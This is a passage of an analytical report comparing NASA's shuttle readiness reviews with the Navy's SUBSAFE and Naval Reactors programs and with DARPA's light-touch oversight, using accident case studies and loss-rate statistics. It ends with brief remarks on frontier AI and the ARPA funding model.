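| II | Shuttle program manager, Houston | Brief mentions of erosion, described as no concern |
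| I | NASA headquarters | Briefings that described the erosion but judged it safe to fly |

None of the readiness paperwork for *Challenger* mentioned the O-rings. Levels I and II depended on what Marshall told them, so they added very little protection against this fault, even though four approvals in series should make a dangerous launch rare under Heimann's theory.

Until 1983, Marshall had to report all problems with flight-critical hardware, and any trends, to Level II. The safety director in Houston then proposed dropping most of these reports, and later said he wanted to streamline the system. The Rogers Commission found that none of Marshall's monthly problem lists from 1984 and 1985 went to Level II management. This is fairly direct evidence that cutting paperwork can remove protection. But the reports might not have stopped the Challenger launch, because headquarters heard about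 the O-ring erosion in March 1984 and again in August 1985, and kept flying both times.

### The call on the eve of launch

On January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature in Florida would fall far below freezing overnight. That evening 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the forecast by telephone. Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues at Thiokol feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly, and the company recommended waiting until the rings reached 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Mulloy challenged their reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

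Thiokol asked for a break, during which a senior vice president told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation over the objections of Boisjoly and another engineer. Lund testified to the Rogers Commission that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove the motor would work, but this time they had ended up trying to prove it would not. The launch director and the managers at Levels I and II never heard about the argument. *Challenger* lifted off the next morning with its seals at about 31°F and broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

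Boisjoly had admitted during the call that he could not put numbers on his concern, and someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. But the commission's table of past flights shows a fairly clear link between cold and seal problems. The seals between segments had suffered damage or heating on all four flights with joints colder than 65°F, but on only three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. The stronger leak test does not explain the difference. Among the 15 flights after NASA adopted it for these joints, the seals had problems on all four cold flights and on two of the 11 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the six with problems would be only about 1 percent (15/1,365).

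Thiokol also had laboratory results. In 1985 it had squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as the joint opened at ignition. At 100°F the rubber kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

The safety staff were supposed to spot such patterns, but NASA had cut their numbers. The chief engineer at headquarters, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Marshall's reliability director reported to the head of engineering, who oversaw hardware development. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

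### One in 100, or one in 100,000

Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one.

*Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) describes how some of the low figures arose. A contractor found that solid rockets had failed about once in 40 flights. The NASA office paying for the study instead assumed a rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment". An Air Force review found no quantitative justification for this and suggested about 1 in 100.

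The shuttle's first 24 successful flights could not settle the argument, because a run that long is likely even if the risk of losing a shuttle is 1 in 100 per flight. By 2011, two shuttles had been lost in 135 flights, or about one in every 68. If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

### Foam on every flight

*Columbia* launched on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour, making a hole. During the return to Earth on February 1, hot gas entered the wing through the hole. The orbiter broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

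The shuttle's design requirements did not allow for foam strikes. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), foam may have come off on every flight. It had come off the same part of the tank on about a tenth of the flights with usable pictures. NASA had expected to replace damaged heat-shield tiles from the beginning, so the strikes came to look like a maintenance expense. Flight readiness reviews classed them as "in-family", meaning within past experience.

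In October 2002 a large piece of foam from this part of the tank hit one of the boosters. Managers had formally recorded earlier foam losses there as anomalies, but this time they assigned only a lower-ranking "action". They set its deadline after the next flight, then postponed it until after *Columbia*'s. The board found no series of memos showing engineers' growing concern, as there had been before *Challenger*.

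This time engineers became alarmed after launch, when they saw film of the strike. Staff at the Kennedy launch center asked the Defense Department to photograph the orbiter in space. Shuttle managers canceled the request and apologized to the military because the engineers had not gone through "proper channels". Another team had to show a "mandatory need" for pictures, but managers did not explain how, and the team could hardly prove that the wing was damaged without them.

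Without images of Columbia's wing, engineers relied on a computer model called Crater, which Boeing applied to an impact 400 times outside its validated range. They described the result as uncertain, but the summary given to the mission's managers omitted that warning. Linda Ham, who chaired the management team, was also due to manage launch integration for the next shuttle flight, which a serious foam problem would have delayed. Safety representatives at the meetings agreed with everyone else.

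Bureaucracy worked against safety on *Columbia*, because a rule about official channels helped block photographs of the shuttle, the only check that might have revealed the hole in its wing. Photographs would not have guaranteed a rescue, although NASA later judged that sending the shuttle *Atlantis* for the crew would have been difficult but feasible.

In 1986, the Rogers Commission called for more independent safety oversight. In 2003, the safety engineers still depended on the program they were checking. NASA had cut their numbers, expecting contractors to take more responsibility, and investigators found one person holding three safety posts.

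### Competing explanations

The best-known explanation is probably the "normalization of deviance", an idea the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed in a 1996 book on *Challenger*. According to *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006), NASA accepted one O-ring anomaly and then more, until flying with damaged rings became routine. Each decision set a precedent, and reviewers compared new damage with the precedent instead of the original design, which allowed for no erosion. In 1981 a ring lost 0.053 inches of rubber. By 1984 Thiokol would accept a loss of up to 0.090 inches, because a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a laboratory test. Shuttle flights continued even after a nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches in 1985.

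This explains how people who followed the rules could approve something so dangerous. It does not explain Apollo 13, because nobody had seen the switches malfunction before. It also gives little help in identifying dangerous anomalies in advance, since NASA accepted many that never destroyed anything. Some engineers, such as Ray and Boisjoly, never accepted the damage as normal.

The *Columbia* board adopted Vaughan's explanation, but she worked for the board and wrote a chapter of its report, so its agreement is not independent confirmation. The standard account of *Challenger* has a similar weakness. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that journalists and academics have relied on the Rogers Commission's evidence and mostly added analysis that supports the commission's "bad communication" thesis.

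Another explanation is pressure from schedules and budgets. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising cheap, frequent flights. By his own account, Mulloy asked during the call about the cold, in roughly these words, whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Before *Columbia*, managers were trying to deliver a part of the International Space Station by February 2004. Pressure helps explain why NASA kept flying while engineers worked on repairs, and why it cut safety staff. But pressure alone cannot explain why managers kept launching despite these two faults, because the same managers, under the same pressure, stopped launches for others.

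Jones, a NASA engineer, thinks both explanations start too late. Early in Apollo, a team calculated that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely from the Moon. NASA's administrator feared that publishing such estimates could do "irreparable harm", and the agency stopped making them. Its engineers then designed the shuttle without calculating the overall risk. They put the crew beside the fuel tanks instead of above them, used a fragile heat shield and left out an escape system.

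This is a good explanation of why the faults were so deadly. Foam from a tank cannot hit a capsule that sits on top of it, and an escape rocket might have saved *Challenger*'s crew. The claim that risk analysis would have changed the design is less convincing. The Apollo estimate proved far too pessimistic, and the office that changed 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,000 showed how easily managers could alter an unwelcome number. NASA chose the design to save money and weight, and might have overruled a better estimate too. The lack of risk analysis also does not explain why managers launched *Challenger* on an unusually cold morning despite the engineers' warning.

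### What the reviews did stop

NASA's reviews also caught serious faults. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that NASA stopped launches, sometimes for months, to deal with faulty wiring and with cracked metal balls in a strut assembly. Engineers could see clearly how either might destroy a shuttle. The delays may have saved crews, but those over the strut and another fault left no slack in the space station schedule, which made managers more reluctant to stop launches over foam.

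*Challenger* had several delays in its last week. *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident* (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006) lists a postponement on January 26 because of the weather forecast and a failed attempt on January 27, when technicians struggled with a hatch handle. High crosswinds then ended that attempt. On the last morning, managers also waited for ice on the launch pad to melt. They were willing to hold a launch when the wind exceeded a written limit, but they had no written limit for the temperature of the seals. Mulloy objected to creating one the night before a launch.

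The delays probably made the Challenger accident more likely. Forecasters predicted rain and temperatures in the mid-sixties for January 26, so postponing moved the launch from a mild day to a freezing one.

The reviews missed these faults because the reviewers relied on the same information or shared the same assumptions. Before Apollo 13, three organizations relied on the same incorrect specification. Before *Challenger*, the upper levels of readiness review relied on Marshall's summaries, and a fifth level would have received the same ones. Many managers also assumed that the backup ring would usually work. Before *Columbia*, nearly everyone assumed that foam could damage only tiles. In the shuttle program, the people who should have questioned these assumptions answered to, or depended on, the managers whose work they were checking.

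New evidence could have corrected each assumption with modest effort. Someone could have tested whether a thermostat would open safely at 65 volts, or plotted every flight's seal damage against temperature. NASA had never tested what foam would do to the front edge of a wing. When investigators did so after the Columbia accident, the foam punched a hole about 16 inches across.

But ordering a test is not enough if the program manager can fly before the results arrive. The *Columbia* board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, made up of engineers outside the program manager's chain of command. These engineers would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only they could waive them. The board based this recommendation partly on a comparison with the Navy's submarine programs.

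## Why has the US Navy never lost a submarine certified under its safety program?

The Navy created SUBSAFE, the submarineTsafety program that most impressed the *Columbia* board, in response to the deadliest submarine loss in American history. On April 10, 1963, USS *Thresher*, the first of a new class of fast, deep-diving nuclear submarines, sank during a test dive about 200 miles off New England. All 129 people aboard died, including 17 civilians.

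The Navy never established the exact cause. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint in the engine room probably failed, and the crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped the flooding. Salt spray shorted electrical components, the reactor shut down, and the boat lost propulsion. The crew then tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air lines froze and blocked the flow.

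The shipyard had evidence before *Thresher* sailed that many of the submarine's pipe joints were bad. It had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints, sealed with a melted silver alloy instead of a weld, that had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. During the boat's last stay in the yard, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, as many as they could check without delaying the ship. About 14 percent were substandard. If the other joints were similar, *Thresher* had more than 400 bad ones, or at least 250 after allowing for ordinary sampling error. The boat sailed without anyone testing the rest.

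Some specialists doubt that a joint failed first. Bruce Rule, who analyzed underwater sound recordings for the Navy, argued that an electrical fault stopped the reactor's coolant pumps before any major flooding. A reactor safety rule may also have made things worse. After an emergency shutdown, crews had to close off the steam to keep the reactor from cooling too fast, which left *Thresher* without the power to drive itself toward the surface. The Navy later adopted a faster restart procedure. On either account, the ballast system failed when the crew needed it, so that repair was worth making.

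### What happens when a yard replaces a valve

The Navy created SUBSAFE 54 days after the sinking and issued its certification rules that December. The rules cover only the pressure hull, the pipes that carry seawater, the ballast system and whatever else keeps the sea out or helps the boat recover from flooding. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

Some of the first changes were to the hardware, and these would have made submarines safer even without more paperwork. According to *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), the investigators recommended more high-pressure air compressors for the ballast system, and designers added levers that let the crew close seawater valves from a central panel.

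The paperwork controls what happens to that hardware afterwards. When a shipyard replaces a seawater valve, the job goes roughly like this:

1. Planners identify the valve as inside the boundary and write down the work and the standards it must meet. Someone with the authority to do so signs to open the boundary, a procedure called re-entry control.
2. The yard obtains a valve of the right material, with records to prove it, and inspects the valve on arrival.
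3. Workers install the valve and sign for what they did. Others test the welds and put the pipe under pressure.
4. A person independent of the job checks that the records are complete before anyone closes the re-entry.
5. At the end of the overhaul, auditors examine a sample of the records and of the installed equipment.
6. The program manager presents the whole package to a certifying admiral. After successful sea trials, a second review decides whether the boat may operate without restrictions.

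The Navy calls the records "objective quality evidence" and keeps them for the life of the submarine. If a weld record is missing, the Navy does not accept the weld, however good the welder was. This bureaucratic rule addresses a problem the investigators had found on *Thresher*, where records for some of the work were incomplete or missing. An engineer can't tell which of 3,000 joints to worry about without a record of who made them or what materials they used.

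Certification can also lapse. The Navy schedules inspections of the hull and critical equipment, and a boat that misses one can lose permission to submerge unless headquarters grants a waiver.

### Three offices that can say no

NASA and the Navy began comparing their safety practices in August 2002, six months before the loss of *Columbia*. The first volume of their findings (NASA, 2002) describes how the Navy divides control over a submarine. The program manager is responsible for cost, schedule and making sure the boat complies with the rules. A separate engineering directorate owns the technical requirements, and the program manager cannot relax any of them without the directorate's approval. The *Columbia* board wanted NASA to copy this independent technical authority. A third office runs the certification process and audits everyone who does SUBSAFE work, including headquarters.

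All three offices attend when the program manager presents the certification package, and any of them can stop the process until the others have dealt with its objection. The reviews are in series, like the readiness reviews before *Challenger*, but they are less likely to miss the same problem because each office looks at different things. SUBSAFE's auditors also examine original records and the equipment itself, not summaries from the level below.

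The separation isn't perfect. In 2003, the safety office and the program managers for boats in overhaul worked under the same admiral, who also certified those boats. Disputes could be taken above the engineers to the head of the Naval Sea Systems Command or, for new boats, to an assistant secretary of the Navy. The command had also let some shipyards approve minor departures from the requirements, partly because it was losing staff.

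### Rickover's exception

The reactor falls under a different system, run by Naval Reactors, which Captain (later Admiral) Hyman Rickover founded in 1948 and led for almost 34 years. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, which made it hard for either to control him. When the Navy was about to force him into retirement in 1953, his supporters in Congress got him promoted instead. After he left in 1982, President Reagan wrote the arrangement into an executive order, and Congress later made it law. The director is a four-star admiral who serves eight years, reports to both the Navy and the Energy Department, and can go directly to the secretary of the Navy.

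Naval Reactors therefore faces much less friction from above than most military programs do, and it has few internal layers of management. NASA (2003), in the second volume of the comparison, counted about 380 people at headquarters, 300 of them engineers. Some 25 section heads reported directly to the director, generally with no more than two technical levels below them. Even the head of public communications had to have technical training.

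Contractors and crews get far less freedom:

- The director interviews every officer who applies to run a reactor and decides whom to accept.
- Naval Reactors keeps its own representatives at shipyards and laboratories. The heads of those offices write to the director every two weeks.
- Four organizations, including the shipyard and the crew, must agree unanimously on each test of a new reactor. Any of them can halt a test.
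- Examiners test each ship's engineering department every year, and operators must requalify every two years.
- The main contractors receive their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonus for finishing early.

The last arrangement gives contractors little reason to save money, but it also takes away a reason to hide a problem that would delay delivery.

By 2003 Naval Reactors had accumulated over 5,400 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If accidents happened at random once every 1,800 reactor-years on average, there would be about a 5 percent chance of going that long without one, so the true rate is probably lower. The record is partly due to design. NASA's team noted that naval reactors have large safety margins and respond slowly to most faults, which gives operators time to correct mistakes. A shuttle had neither advantage during launch.

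The *Columbia* board cited Naval Reactors as another example of technical authority kept separate from program management. The comparison is misleading in one respect because, as NASA's team pointed out, Naval Reactors settles technical disputes within its own chain of command, much as the shuttle program did. In *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*, Bowman (2003), then the director of Naval Reactors, attributed its success to clear, centralized authority, with all decisions passing through the director. The office is independent of the managers who build the rest of the submarine, but nobody inside it can overrule the director.

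The Navy's reactor program has no separate safety office with a veto, because Rickover wanted every engineer to feel responsible for safety. This can work when the leader is an expert, stays for years and insists on hearing objections, but it would be dangerous without such a leader. Outside review is also limited. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, examines new designs, and congressional auditors occasionally review the program.

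### How many losses should there have been?

The Navy counts 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. The Navy has lost one submarine since SUBSAFE began, the uncertified USS *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Leveson wrote in 2011 that no certified boat had been lost in nearly fifty years, and the Navy has lost no submarine at sea since then.

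Submarines improved enormously between the First World War and *Thresher*, which weakens the usual comparison with the whole period from 1915. Leveson's list contains only three losses after 1945. USS *Cochino* sank in 1949 after battery explosions and fire, and USS *Stickleback* sank in 1958 after a collision with a destroyer escort. Of these, only *Thresher* sank from the kind of failure SUBSAFE exists to prevent. Earlier boats had also sunk from such failures, including USS *Squalus*, which flooded through an air valve in 1939.

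Each row of this table projects an earlier rate over the 63.5 years from June 1963 to December 2026:

| Earlier losses used | Rate | Losses expected since | Actual losses since |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outside combat, 1915–1963 | 16 in 48 years | 21 | 1 |
| All outside combat, from September 1945 | 3 in 17.6 years | 11 | 1 |
| Flooding without a collision or fire, 1915–1963 | At least 6 in 48 years | 8 | 0 |
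| Flooding without a collision or fire, from September 1945 | 1 in 17.6 years | 4 | 0 |

The last row assumes that something other than flooding sank *Scorpion*, which is likely but not certain.

Submarines clearly became safer after 1963, but the figures are weaker evidence of why. If the postwar loss rate had never changed, the chance that at least three of the four losses since 1945 would come before SUBSAFE would be about 3 percent, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But excluding *Thresher*, the loss that prompted the program, raises that chance to about 12 percent. Only one postwar loss involved flooding, and the chance that it would come before the program began is about 22 percent.

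Adjusting for fleet size hardly changes the result. The Navy had about 140 submarines in the late 1960s and has had about 70 since 2000. By a rough count, the fleet averaged about 100 over the whole period, much the same as between 1946 and 1963.

Better technology is a more serious rival explanation. Welded joints replaced many brazed ones, and better navigation and sonar made some collisions easier to avoid. Nuclear boats no longer had to surface regularly to recharge huge batteries, which could give off explosive hydrogen. SUBSAFE required some of the improvements, so its effect is hard to separate from that of better engineering. But nuclear submarines also went deeper and faster, which left crews less time to recover from a mistake.

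The loss of *Scorpion* is weak evidence that skipping SUBSAFE was fatal. The Navy wanted the submarine back at sea quickly in 1967, so the chief of naval operations approved a shorter overhaul and postponed its SUBSAFE work. *Scorpion* never received the improved emergency ballast system, and it sank a year later. But Leveson writes that one of its own torpedoes most likely exploded inside the boat, and Sullivan told Congress that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. Other investigators have suggested a battery explosion or flooding. Because SUBSAFE may not have saved *Scorpion*, leaving it out does little to strengthen the Navy's claim that it has never lost a certified submarine.

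USS *San Francisco* provides better evidence. In January 2005 it hit an undersea mountain at high speed. The collision killed one sailor, injured many others and tore open the forward ballast tanks. The pressure hull held, the crew used the emergency system to blow the remaining tanks, and the boat surfaced and reached Guam. That same system had failed on *Thresher*. SUBSAFE did nothing to prevent the collision, but the systems it certifies probably saved more than a hundred people.

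The program certifies that a submarine is watertight, while other people are responsible for dangers such as fire. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to USS *Miami* in dry dock, and the Navy scrapped the submarine because repairs would have cost too much.

### The Soviet fleet

The Soviet Union and Russia built about 250 nuclear submarines, against about 200 in the United States. Five sank at sea with crews aboard:

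| Submarine | Year | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-8 | 1970 | Fire, then flooding | 52 |
| K-429 | 1983 | Flooded through an open ventilation valve | 16 |
| K-219 | 1986 | Explosion in a missile tube | 4 at the time |
| *Komsomolets* | 1989 | Fire | 42 |
| *Kursk* | 2000 | Torpedo explosion | 118 |

The Soviet fleet also had several fatal reactor accidents. In 1961 a coolant leak on K-19 gave eight men lethal doses of radiation. In 1985 a reactor on K-431 went critical during refueling and killed ten people.

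The Soviet navy lost these submarines despite having plenty of bureaucracy. In the most revealing case, the captain of K-429 objected that neither the boat nor his hastily assembled crew was ready, but his superiors ordered him to sea anyway. Nobody properly checked the ventilation valves before the first dive. An American program manager would have needed two other offices to agree before sending a boat out of the yard, and neither office was responsible for the fleet's schedule.

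The comparison is a poor test of SUBSAFE, though. Four of the five boats sank after fires or explosions, which SUBSAFE does not cover. Soviet designers also accepted greater risks to catch up with the Americans, and their shipyards had serious quality problems. The counts are small too. Britain and France have together built about fifty nuclear submarines without losing one, but even at the Soviet rate they would have expected to lose only one. The reactor accidents are a stronger contrast, but they are better evidence for Naval Reactors than for SUBSAFE.

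### When standards became goals

After two decades without a flooding loss, SUBSAFE had begun to decay. In 1984 the Naval Sea Systems Command ordered a review of the program, and in September 1985 it set up an independent office to strengthen audits. The auditors found discrepancies, and several certified components failed or caused incidents. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of senior experts to investigate, and the *Challenger* accident made their work more urgent. According to Sullivan, they found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and people had started to treat standards as goals rather than requirements.

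NASA had been drifting in the same way with its O-rings. The Navy went looking for the problem before it lost a submarine, which is the best argument for an audit office that the program manager doesn't control. But the episode also gives skeptics some support, because compliance had been slipping for an unknown time and no submarine sank. Either the submarines had enough margin to survive sloppy work, or the Navy was lucky, or some of the neglected requirements had never mattered much.

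A fraud at one of the Navy's suppliers raises the same question more sharply. Bradken owned a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, that made steel castings for submarine hulls. From 1985 to 2017 its metallurgist, Elaine Thomas, falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry produced for the Navy. Thomas later said some of the tests had seemed pointless to her because the Navy required them at −100°F. Bradken paid $10.9 million to settle the case in 2020, and in 2022 a judge sentenced Thomas to two and a half years in prison.

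SUBSAFE depends on records, and for 32 years some of them were false. In 2017 a laboratory employee noticed altered test cards and exposed the fraud. The shipbuilders, inspectors and auditors who handled the paperwork had all missed it because they relied on the same laboratory, so requiring another signature would not have helped.

Independent retesting would very likely have caught the false results. If the Navy had sent one in 50 batches, chosen at random, to a different laboratory, the chance of missing all 240 false results would have been under 1 percent (0.98²⁴⁰), assuming that a retest would show the defect. This would have added little work compared with collecting the certificates, which the Navy was already doing.

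Prosecutors reported no evidence that any hull had failed, but the Navy spent more to check and maintain the affected boats. Thomas may have been right that the test was stricter than necessary. If so, that was a reason to ask the technical authority, which can change a requirement after studying the consequences. An employee who secretly waives a rule removes a safety margin that everyone else believes is still there.

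Naval Reactors has had false records too. In 2007 the Navy relieved the captain of USS *Hampton* after discovering that sailors had skipped checks of the reactor's water chemistry and filled in the logs anyway. No accident followed, and the Navy found out within weeks or months instead of decades, because outsiders regularly examine a ship's reactor department.

The *Columbia* board described SUBSAFE as relatively immune to budget pressure, but two months after the board's report, Sullivan told Congress that staff cuts made him worry about the Navy's ability to oversee submarine construction and repair.

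### What it costs

SUBSAFE's total cost is hard to isolate because its inspections are part of the price of building and repairing every boat. Leveson estimates that 40,000 people are involved in submarine safety, many of them employees of private contractors.

A new attack submarine costs more than $4 billion and carries about 130 people. At $13 million per life, roughly the figure US regulators use, losing one would cost about $6 billion. If SUBSAFE has prevented between four and eight losses since 1963, as the flooding rows of the table imply, its benefit has averaged roughly $380 million to $760 million a year. If the program takes up 5 percent of the working time of those 40,000 people, at $150,000 a year each, it costs $300 million a year. At 10 percent it costs $600 million, and whether it is worth that depends on how many losses it really prevented.

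This leaves out the time boats spend in the yard, which was the main complaint in the 1960s. Full overhauls reportedly grew from nine months to as many as 36 once they included SUBSAFE work. The program's demands for better components and more inspections also created shortages of critical parts such as seawater piping. The Navy was trying to track Soviet missile submarines at the time, and every boat in dry dock meant one fewer available for that work. *Scorpion* went without its safety work because admirals judged having fewer boats available to be the greater danger.

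The estimate also leaves out some benefits, such as avoiding the grounding of a whole class of submarines, which could follow the loss of one. This happened in part after *Thresher* sank, when the Navy restricted how deep every boat could dive.

### Charts that kept visitors out

The Navy produced another famous management system in the same period. In 1958 the Special Projects Office, which was developing the Polaris submarine-launched missile, introduced PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. Planners drew a network of all the tasks in the project and gave each an optimistic duration a, a most likely duration m and a pessimistic duration b. They estimated the expected time as

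(a + 4m + b) ÷ 6,

and added up the times along each path through the network. The longest path showed how soon the project could finish and which delays would matter.

Polaris went to sea in 1960, about three years ahead of the original plan. PERT got much of the credit, and companies and government agencies rushed to adopt it. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky interviewed people from the program for his 1972 book *The Polaris System Development* and found that PERT had contributed little to building the missile. Many technical officers and contractors ignored it or resented it. Its real value was political, because the charts and computers persuaded the Defense Department, Congress and the rest of the Navy that the office had everything under control, so they left it alone.

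The Polaris program used paperwork to keep outsiders from interfering, and it may well have been right to do so, since the missile worked and interference could have delayed it. But officials learned almost nothing from its impressive charts about whether a particular valve would open, and a document that reassured a critic could have hidden a serious fault.

A SUBSAFE record differs from a PERT chart in two ways. It describes a specific object, such as the depth of a weld, so an inspector can check the record against the object. And if the record is missing, the boat stays in port, a rule NASA's team summed up as "no certification, no submarine". The Bradken certificates show that when people stop checking records against the objects, a safety record can give outsiders the same empty reassurance as a PERT chart.

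The *Columbia* board complained that detailed processes had replaced independent checks in the shuttle program, producing masses of data and unwarranted agreement but little real communication.

### What NASA could copy

Besides the two Navy programs, the *Columbia* board held up the Aerospace Corporation as a model. This nonprofit checks rockets for the Air Force and certifies them as ready for launch. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for those launches, against 14.6 percent for commercial ones. That comparison exaggerates the effect of independent checks if, as seems likely, the commercial launches included more unproven rockets. The board also picked organizations with good records and looked for what they had in common, a method that critics have faulted in high-reliability research.

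NASA's team suggested stronger independent engineering and audit offices, regular training based on past accidents, and different ways of making decisions. In the shuttle program, the manager listened to everyone and then decided. One alternative was to give each of three people, including the program manager, a veto, as the Navy does. A 2002 task force had proposed a similar system in which a launch would need three "keys," one held by a safety organization.

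Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the *Columbia* board, wanted a safety process that would still work once schedule pressure returned, without depending on top managers to step in at the right moment, according to SpaceNews.

A serious objection is that program engineers might stop taking responsibility once someone else makes the final decision, which would make extra reviewers less useful. The Navy tries to prevent this by holding program managers accountable for compliance even though they cannot waive the rules. It also requires them to present the evidence in person.

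NASA would have found it harder to copy the Navy's attitude to waivers. SUBSAFE sets requirements that a shipyard can meet, so a waiver is unusual and gets close attention. NASA often set requirements that engineers knew they could not fully meet, and then waived them. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) report in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the shuttle had just over 4,000 components in the most critical category and more than 3,000 waivers at any time. Moving the waivers to an independent office would have changed who signed them, but not the shuttle itself. The Navy could write achievable rules partly because it had built many similar submarines and knew how their pipes and hulls behaved, while NASA had only a handful of orbiters and still did not fully understand why foam came off the tank.

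NASA gave its engineers and safety officials more independence after *Columbia*. The clearest test came in 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded "no-go" on a launch of *Discovery* because of the danger from foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if the orbiter was damaged. *Discovery* returned safely. The two officials' dissent was in writing and reached the top, unlike the engineers' objections the night before the *Challenger* launch, but it was not binding, as a Navy veto is. The shuttle flew 22 missions after *Columbia* without losing a crew, but the chance of that was about 72 percent even at its long-run loss rate.

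## What does DARPA's light oversight show?

The Navy gives three separate offices the power to keep a submarine in port. At DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one manager can design a program, choose who does the work and propose ending it, and has to persuade only a few superiors. DARPA has had few famous accidents, so it looks like good evidence that a technology program can be safe without much friction.

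### A short chain of approval

DARPA (2024) reported about 250 government employees, nearly 100 of them program managers, who together oversaw about 300 projects. Congress gave the agency $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the president has asked for $5.039 billion for 2027, according to DARPA. The 2026 budget works out to roughly $14 million per project.

A new program goes through these steps:

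1. The program manager answers eight questions, such as what is new about the idea, what it will cost and how to measure progress.
2. The head of the manager's technical office agrees to support it.
3. DARPA's director and deputy director approve it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) adds that the office head and the director must also agree to end a project. DARPA program managers may ask outside experts to judge proposals but don't have to. At the National Science Foundation, managers must use review panels and choose projects mainly by the panels' rankings.

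According to DARPA's *Structured for innovation*, the eight questions help determine whether a risk is worth taking, where "risk" mostly means the chance that the technology won't work. Zoldi's *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?* reports that DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said in a May 2026 talk that leaders ask whether each program is moving fast enough and whether it is risky enough. A launch board, by contrast, is supposed to worry about moving too fast or taking too much risk.

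DARPA program managers generally stay three to five years, and about a quarter leave each year. DARPA thinks this turnover makes them work urgently. Critics told the journal *Science* that it also leads managers to repeat old work because nobody remembers it. A manager who leaves after four years will be gone before any slow-acting harm appears.

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. In fiscal year 2020, companies did 62 percent of its research by value, universities 18 percent and government laboratories 11 percent. Injuries at those companies go into the companies' own records, which makes DARPA's accident rate very hard to calculate.

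The agency does have superiors. Congress controls its money, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, testified in May 2026 that he had brought DARPA and several other innovation offices under his leadership (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). But Congress has also removed some friction. In 2015 it repealed a rule that made DARPA submit a strategic plan every two years.

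### Contracts without the standard terms

In 1989 Congress let DARPA use "other transactions", agreements that don't have to follow the government's procurement regulations. They were meant to attract companies that could not or would not follow those rules. Congress extended the authority to the rest of the Pentagon in 1991, and NASA later used similar agreements to help pay for commercial spacecraft.

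Regulations supply most of the terms in an ordinary contract. In an other transaction, officials write whatever terms they think the government needs, as GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) explains. Some of the standard terms are safety rules. An ordinary defense contract for explosives, for example, binds the company to the Pentagon's manual on handling them. An official drafting an other transaction can include the same requirement but has to remember to do so. Laws on workplace safety and pollution apply under both kinds of agreement.

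A procurement rule could plausibly prevent an accident this way as a by-product, but no well-known accident has resulted from a missing clause. The question matters more as these agreements spread beyond early research. The Pentagon committed more than $16 billion to prototypes through them in fiscal year 2024, almost four times DARPA's whole budget. GAO found that the Pentagon doesn't know how many of the prototypes led directly to production. An April 2025 executive order nevertheless directed the Pentagon to prefer other transactions in general, according to MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026).

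### When the ARPA model works

Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney examined this way of funding research in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019). They call it the "ARPA model", after DARPA's original name, the Advanced Research Projects Agency. The model's main elements are administrative flexibility and program directors with the authority to design programs, select projects and manage them actively.

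They argue that the model suits research that meets three conditions. The research should serve a definite mission, since otherwise a program director has no basis for choosing between ideas. The technology should be at the start of its "S-curve", a common pattern in which performance improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. And the existing system should be bad at developing the technology, perhaps because investors can't judge the idea or because people who need each other's knowledge never meet. A public program director has much less to add if companies are already investing heavily in the technology.

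Their subject is how to get breakthroughs, but the S-curve condition also helps explain the lack of disasters. A technology at the bottom of the curve usually exists as a few prototypes that don't work very well. Few people depend on it, and a fault harms only those nearby.

Frontier AI doesn't meet at least two of the three conditions, because it is improving fast and private companies already spend enormous sums on it. According to Zoldi, Winchell said DARPA isn't trying to compete with the companies that build the leading models. It works on problems they neglect, such as cutting power consumption and mathematically verifying what a model will do.

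### Failures over an empty ocean

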